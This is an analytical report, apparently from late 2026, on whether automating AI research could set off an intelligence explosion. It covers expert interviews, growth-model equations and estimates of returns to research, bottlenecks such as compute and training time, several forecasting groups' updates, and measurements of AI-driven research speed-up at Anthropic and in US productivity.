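Seven of the 25 participants worked at frontier AI companies, which Field and colleagues define as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. They invited 182 people, and found seven of the participants through papers on AI that improves itself, eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

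The interviewers asked 14 core questions and often followed up by asking what evidence would change the participant's mind. Severin Field then read the transcripts and grouped the recurring ideas. For the charts, the AI model Claude sorted participants into categories, such as those who saw a clear path to automated research and those who saw major obstacles.

Seventeen participants described much the same sequence, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs whole projects alone. Their predictions diverged after that. Few thought it impossible for AI to improve itself. Field and colleagues write in one place that two participants clearly dismissed the idea and in another that all but one thought it possible. But 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, so participants disagreed mostly about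 how fast and how far the process would go.

Limited computing power came up in 11 interviews and limited data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. One PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which. The student added that AI models tend to learn what is typical. If that is right, AI could run thousands of experiments and still depend on people to choose them. A professor instead saw research as an enormous search through possible designs, which needs computing power and effort but no rare insight. He saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

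#### Company researchers and academics

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants offered several explanations:

- People inside the companies have watched AI improve quickly and have seen earlier objections fail.
- Academic culture rewards criticism, and an academic who talks about an intelligence explosion may look like a crank.
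- Companies depend on investors, so they have a reason to exaggerate.
- People who already believe in rapid progress leave universities to join the companies.

The interviews can't show how much each explanation matters. This may become harder for outside researchers to work out, because companies may not release AI that can do AI research. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to use such AI only internally.

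The divide was also incomplete. The professor who saw no obstacle was on the optimistic side, and one company researcher thought that self-improvement was already happening gradually.

#### Why the interviews can't measure opinion

Field and colleagues looked for people who had thought about the subject, and asked participants to recommend others who might disagree with them. This is a good way to find arguments, but it makes the counts hard to interpret, because a researcher who considers the topic silly is less likely to publish on it or spend an hour discussing it. Twenty of the 25 participants called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Even if they had been a random sample, the share of all researchers who agree could be from about 59% to 93%.

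The number of transcripts that mention an idea can also differ from the number of people who believe it. Eleven people brought up computing power, but some of the other 14 might have agreed that it was a limit if it had come up. Field was the only person who grouped the ideas, so his groupings can't be compared with a second reader's.

### A model of the feedback loop

To estimate how fast AI could improve once it does all AI research, Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists developed for innovation in general:

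d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*b*) × *E*^*c*

*A* is the level of AI technology, for example how much useful work software does with a given amount of computing power. *E* is research effort. The number *b* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the technology improves, and *c* measures how much extra effort helps. If *c* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If *c* is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

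Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *G*:

*G* = *E*^*c* / *A*^*b*

With a fixed number of researchers, *G* falls as *A* rises, because the remaining ideas are harder. Companies can make up for this by hiring. If AI does all the research, and software twice as good lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, then *E* is proportional to *A*, and *G* is proportional to *A*^(*c*−*b*). The growth rate rises if *c* is greater than *b*, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if *c* is smaller.

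For *G* to increase tenfold, *A* must increase by a factor of 10^(1/(*c*−*b*)). That factor is 100 if *c* − *b* is 0.5, but ten billion if *c* − *b* is 0.1.

In this model, 1/*G* falls by *c* − *b* in each unit of time, so a growth rate that starts at *g* becomes ten times higher after 0.9 / ((*c* − *b*) × *g*). Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that better software alone doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months, which makes *g* about 0.154 per month.

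| *c* − *b* | Rise in *A* needed for tenfold growth | Doublings of *A* | Time after full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 6.6 | 12 months |
| 0.39 | about 370-fold | 8.5 | 15 months |
| 0.1 | ten-billion-fold | 33 | 58 months |
| 0 or less | not possible | – | never |

The value 0.39 comes from the averages that Chan and colleagues use, 1.40 for *c* and 1.01 for *b*. They get about 17 months instead of 15 because they add up whole doublings and let the first one take the full 4.5 months, although growth would already be speeding up during it.

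Two people who agree on the whole mechanism can therefore give very different forecasts. Someone who assumes a value of 0.39 expects AI progress to become ten times faster in well under two years, while someone who assumes 0.1 expects this to take almost five years, and to happen only if software can improve ten-billion-fold before reaching a limit.

#### Where the equation stops working

If *c* is greater than *b*, the model predicts infinite progress at a finite date. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that, with *c* − *b* at 0.39, this would happen after 16.65 months, less than two months after the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value. Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that he isn't sure anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality. People who use the equation expect it to stop fitting before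 then, just as exponential growth in an animal population stops when food runs out.

Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 three researchers fitted a curve of the same kind to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. The curve matched that long record but did not reliably predict the following decades.

For AI progress to become ten times faster, the model only has to hold until software is a few hundred times better. Infinite growth would require much more, but the form of the equation still matters. Ord points out that the growth rate could rise with the logarithm of *A* instead of a power of *A*, in which case progress would still accelerate, but far more gradually. If *A* started at 10 in some unit, it would have to reach ten billion before the growth rate was ten times higher.

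### How strong are the returns to research?

Growth speeds up if the ratio *c*/*b* is above 1. Researchers can estimate this ratio from history. If a technology has improved at a steady rate, growth in research effort must have just offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. For example, if software efficiency doubled 14 times while research effort doubled ten times, the ratio is 14/10, or 1.4.

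Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimates of the ratio for three areas of AI research. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, which is the main evidence that automated AI research would accelerate. The 90% intervals are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, for which the growth rate would fall.

The estimates could be too high because computing power grew rapidly over the same period. Some improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains only when developers have a lot of computing power. Crediting these gains to researchers alone makes research look more productive than it would be with a fixed number of chips. The estimates could also be too low because most leave out improvements made after a model's main training. Ho and Whitfill measured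 effort by counting paper authors, which could bias the result either way.

The average value of *c*, 1.40, is a reason for caution. In the economic theory that Ord describes, *c* is at most 1, because additional researchers get in each other's way. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6. If *c* is instead 1 and the ratio is unchanged, *b* is 0.72 and *c* − *b* is 0.28, so the growth rate would take 21 months to rise tenfold instead of 15.

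The problem is clearer when effort jumps suddenly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if AI as good as an expert costs no more to run than today's systems. Frontier companies now employ thousands. With *c* at 1.40, a thousandfold increase in effort would immediately make progress about 16,000 times faster, which is not believable. Chan and colleagues avoid this result by starting from today's pace, and they warn that economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few percent a year.

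### What could slow the loop

The equation includes only effort and the difficulty of finding ideas. Researchers who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen usually point to something the equation omits.

#### Computing power

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on chips. If small experiments reliably predict what will work in the largest models, a million AI researchers could test many ideas using little computing power for each. If ideas have to be tested at nearly full scale, most of those researchers would be waiting for chips.

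According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. Nobody knows whether experiments need to grow this way. Developers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better research might improve these predictions.

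METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) might have helped to settle the matter, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next twelve months but has no confidence in that conclusion.

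#### Data and tasks that resist automation

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, because a computer can quickly measure whether a change to a program made it faster. In biology, measuring the result may require waiting for a laboratory experiment.

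Tasks that AI can't speed up limit how much faster a whole project can go. If they take 10% of the project's time today, the project can become at most ten times faster, even if everything else takes no time. If they take 20%, the limit is five times. Interviewees who thought AI would struggle to choose good ideas were describing one such task. Theoretical work that Chan and colleagues cite finds that automation can overcome this kind of limit if it spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. They add that no one has data on which tasks will remain.

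#### Waiting time

Training a leading AI model can take three months or more. Ord argues that models of an intelligence explosion have neglected the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes. Growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless that time shrinks toward zero, however large the improvements become.

A fixed delay doesn't rule out a tenfold speed-up. In the version of the model Li and colleagues analyse, the growth rate is eventually multiplied by *c*/*b* during each delay. With a ratio of 1.39, the growth rate rises tenfold after about seven delays, which is 21 months if each delay lasts three months and seven years if each lasts a year. The length of the delay could therefore determine whether a speed-up happens within two years or only within thirty.

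In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude that developers may be able to work around long training runs and expensive experiments, so a runaway loop could still happen. One possible workaround is to keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues also mention this option but say it is unclear how far it can go.

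The evidence slightly favors acceleration after full automation, since the central estimates of the ratio are all above 1. But those estimates come from years when companies were buying far more chips each year. If experiments need ever more computing power, the estimates would be weak evidence about a loop that runs on software alone.

### From faster AI to faster technology

An intelligence explosion in software would speed up technology in general only if AI were also good at research in other fields, companies used enough of their chips for that research, and laboratories and factories could keep up.

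The growth equation can describe other technologies, but they lack the feedback loop in which better AI can design better AI. If *c* is 0.5 for battery research, a hundredfold increase in effort would make progress ten times faster at first. Progress would slow down again as the easier ideas ran out, unless the effort kept growing. Sustaining the tenfold rate would therefore require an AI workforce that keeps expanding or keeps getting better at the work.

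Physical work is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a new drug takes four years of research and six years of trials. If AI reduced the research to one day, each drug would still take six years, which is only about 1.7 times faster. But the rate of progress also depends on how many drugs arrive each year. If companies started ten times as many trials, ten times as many drugs would arrive each year, beginning about six years later. Companies would need far more patients, laboratories and factories, and regulators would have to assess ten times as many results. This kind of speed-up is therefore very unlikely within two years, though it could easily happen within thirty.

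Chan and colleagues take an intelligence explosion seriously, but they accept that even AI that surpasses people in general might not speed up technology much. They mention the time needed for experiments, supply chains of specialized materials and regulatory compliance.

Slower feedback loops could remove some of these limits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, consider three loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, or expands the whole chain of production behind chips. They think the two hardware loops might start more gradually but could still become very fast, even if the software loop never started or soon ran out.

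By definition, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) could build the chip factories and run the laboratories. The models usually start earlier, when AI can do AI research but robots may still be years from doing that physical work. A person could therefore expect faster AI research to do little for other technology and still give a high probability on the tenfold question.

### Probabilities from models and individual experts

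Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate probabilities from the model. They simulated what happens after AI takes over AI research, varying four things: how much progress speeds up at first, how strong the returns to research are, how far software can improve, and how much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way.

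A study published by Forethought gives about a 60% chance that better software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten, according to the organization's summary. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including the contribution of more computing power. The estimates imply about a 40% chance of three to ten years' worth of progress and about a 40% chance of less than three.

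Davidson and Houlden call their model "extremely basic" and put little faith in the exact numbers. Their estimate of the limits of software is especially uncertain, because it rests partly on various people's guesses. In an online discussion, one of them agreed that the range for these limits should be much wider, which would raise the probability of very dramatic intelligence explosions. Assuming lower returns to research would reduce it.

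Chan and colleagues don't give an overall probability. The group of 22 includes the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They conclude that there is a coherent path to an intelligence explosion that fits the existing evidence, and that the stakes justify preparing for one. They write that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to set one off. Their paper doesn't independently support the Forethought study, because Tom Davidson co-wrote both.

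#### The AI Futures Project's change of view

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

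Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

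METR's report was the main reason for the change in November. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then, so they kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7 figure. In these, the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

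The model gave this observation less than a 4% chance. That could mean a rare event occurred, but it could also mean the model is wrong, in which case the unlikely histories this method relies on are a poor guide too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no strong conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the forecast doesn't depend on one model. However, several of them extend the same recent trend at Anthropic, so they could all be wrong together. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that increase, as METR guesses, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times.

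Other close observers reacted less strongly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The dispute over *b* and *c* is about whether it does.

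#### How these forecasts compare with the survey answers

The clearest difference is in the dates. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, the combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. HLMI is a harder milestone because it includes physical work and must cost less than human labor, and the survey respondents answered before the events that changed Lifland and colleagues' minds. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but a small group of people who study rapid AI progress full time would probably expect it sooner than a broad sample of researchers anyway.

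The modelers' forecasts of what would follow such milestones are not obviously bolder than the survey respondents'. Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance that ten years of AI progress would happen in one, and the median survey respondent gave a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up in all technology within two years. The figures can't be compared directly. The survey question covers more of the economy, which should lower the answer, but it also allows twice as long and is about a world where machines can already do physical work, which should raise it.

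The growth model also suggests why someone might be unsure whether a speed-up would be rapid or slow, and that uncertainty could lead to answers of 20% and 80%. If returns to research are strong, AI progress speeds up within a year or two of automation. If they are weak, the software loop never accelerates, and faster progress has to come from more chips, robots and factories, which take longer to build.

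## Signs of acceleration measured by late 2026

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) did not exist in late 2026, so nobody could yet observe whether it made technological progress ten times faster. But AI companies and outside researchers had begun to measure whether AI was already speeding anything up. Their figures cover how fast AI researchers work, how fast AI systems improve, and how fast technology in general advances.

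Speeding up one stage of technological progress does not necessarily speed up the next. If a laboratory runs twice as many experiments but each brings half as much improvement, because researchers have already tried the easy ideas, its models improve no faster than before. Models could also improve twice as fast while the number of new drugs and batteries developed each year stayed the same.

### Research work inside AI companies

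The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale that Epoch AI developed and Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

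Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records of July 2026, which it sorted into 542 categories at various levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. A grader that is too generous to Claude would inflate the 26%, though a constant bias is unlikely to explain such a steep rise. The rise may still overstate Claude's improvement, because a modest gain in reliability can move many tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once.

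The index measures who does the work, not how long it takes. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly, Anthropic would complete its research only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger speed-up would have to come from the work that people still direct.

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In informal polls in October, users of its most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and an individual's productivity gain doesn't translate directly into the same gain for the company. In a May review of an earlier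 Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) also objected to the sample size and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Counting people's output is a way to measure acceleration without asking them how productive they feel. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, most of the eightfold increase disappears. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

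METR has also tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR let six AI models continue from a March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 to spend, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people need about 16 hours of work, costing $2,500, for each 1% speed-up, so $10,000 of human work would have produced a speed-up of about 4%. Agents that help a great deal under human direction may therefore add little on their own, at least where people have already found the easy improvements.

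OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it now has an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim doesn't include a figure for how much faster OpenAI's research goes. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that this kind of evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company disclosures.

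Anthropic publishes estimates of its overall speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. A private version of the report had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report that accompanies the model, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. METR's November estimate of roughly two is consistent with these figures, because if AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, AI alone would account for a factor of 1.8.

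### How fast AI systems improve

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can compare models released years apart. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post, reports that progress on the index became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to past data and checking how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures it tested, including the index, showed strong evidence of acceleration.

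AI research assistants are unlikely to have caused this change. Epoch AI attributes it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. A new training method can steepen the trend even if people do all the research. The dates also fit poorly with a feedback loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that in February 2025, a year after the trend steepened, estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not conclusively above zero. One influential study that year found that AI made programmers less productive.

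METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration.

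The size of the change depends on which models one counts. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. With models from all developers, METR gets 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming by AI agents, while mathematics drives more of the recent progress on Epoch's index. If so, the 1.9 figure describes progress in the skills most useful for AI research better than it describes progress overall.

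If the two accelerations multiplied, Anthropic's models would now be improving almost four times as fast as models did before 2024 (2 × 1.9), or 2.8 times as fast using the figure for all developers. This estimate is uncertain because the two figures come from different indexes. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the 1.9. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance to a threefold speed-up lasting two years, but the faster pace had lasted only a year.

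Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's redactions to METR's report by arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

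### The strength of the feedback loop

Even if AI really did cause a doubling, it could be a one-time jump. Cunningham and eight other economists ask whether the acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Unlike the growth model in the previous section, theirs doesn't assume that AI already does all the research.

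In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if

*r* × *u* × *s* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both efficiency and effort to be tripling every year, so *r* is 1. *s* measures how much a model's score on the Epoch index rises as algorithms improve. They estimate it at 6.5, so making algorithms ten times as efficient adds about 15 points. *u* is the gain in research productivity from one more point, and it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

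Cunningham and colleagues estimate *u* by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no help at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. This gives a *u* of ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. The product is then about 0.56, so the loop is too weak to sustain itself. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would make the loop even weaker.

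But the threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The tripling covers only the main round of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list two estimates for the whole process of building a model. The table shows how each would change the threshold if research effort still tripled each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (*r*) | Gain per point needed |
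|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the 9% would be enough. If the staff had really become only twice as productive, the figure would be about 4% per point, which would again fall short. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower *r* and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months.

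The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. If staff became twice as productive between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, as the October polls suggest, the gain per point would pass the 15% threshold if the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart. However, METR gives those polls little weight. Doubling each researcher's output would also less than double total research effort, because experiments need computing power too.

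Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Because the answer reverses so easily, the calculation is more useful for identifying what companies should measure than for deciding whether an acceleration has begun.

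### Technology in general

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI requires only narrow abilities. AI could therefore keep improving at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while improving slowly at messier work.

Official figures show no dramatic speed-up in American productivity. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the Bureau of Labor Statistics' November 5 figures, and *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a Polish news article in Parkiet, gives the revised figures for 2024 and 2025.

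| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour, US businesses outside farming |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since late 2019 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The headline 3.6% is what a year's growth would be if the third quarter's pace continued. Single-quarter figures are a poor guide, since the Bureau had just revised the second quarter's from 1.4% to 2.1%. Growth since 2019 has been faster than in the previous business cycle, but the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of the difference. Growth over the latest year was slower than in 2024, although METR found that AI progress at Anthropic sped up in the same period. A tenfold rise from 2.2% would be 22% a year.

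Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

Since inventions raise productivity only once people use them, a burst of discoveries in 2026 could be under way without appearing in the table.

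### What the measurements can do to the 20% and 80%

Slow productivity growth in 2026 can't refute either answer, because both assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists. The measurements can still change someone's view of how a speed-up would happen.

Suppose a respondent who answered 20% to the two-year question decides that the doubling at Anthropic is twice as likely in a world where HLMI will quickly speed up technology as in one where it won't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, and the answer becomes 33%. The same evidence should usually move the thirty-year answer less. Over thirty years, technology could also speed up through more robots, factories and laboratories, and a faster software loop at one company is little evidence about those. If the doubling were only 1.2 times as likely in a world with a speed-up by year thirty, the thirty-year answer would rise from 80%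 to 83%.

The productivity figures are a reason to lower the two-year answer, since they suggest that large improvements in AI can take years to affect the rest of the economy. But today's firms need people to redesign their work around AI, whereas HLMI could by definition do this better and more cheaply. Stronger evidence would come from measuring how much faster technology was improving in a single industry two years after machines began doing every task there better and more cheaply than people.
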